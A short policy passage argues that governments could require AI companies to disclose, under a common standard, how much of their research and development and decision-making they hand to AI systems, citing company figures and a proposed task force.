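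Governments could require companies to disclose information about work they never submit to anyone, especially how much of their own research AI does. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that companies now report this voluntarily, irregularly and by their own measures. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reports 5.7 workdays of effort by AI agents for each workday of human labour, a figure that nobody can convert into Anthropic's measure or the reverse. Pistillo and colleagues propose that CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, set up a task force to write a minimum standard. Companies would then report how much of the work, reviewing and decision-making they have handed to AI, either to the government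 or in the safety reports that existing and proposed laws call for.
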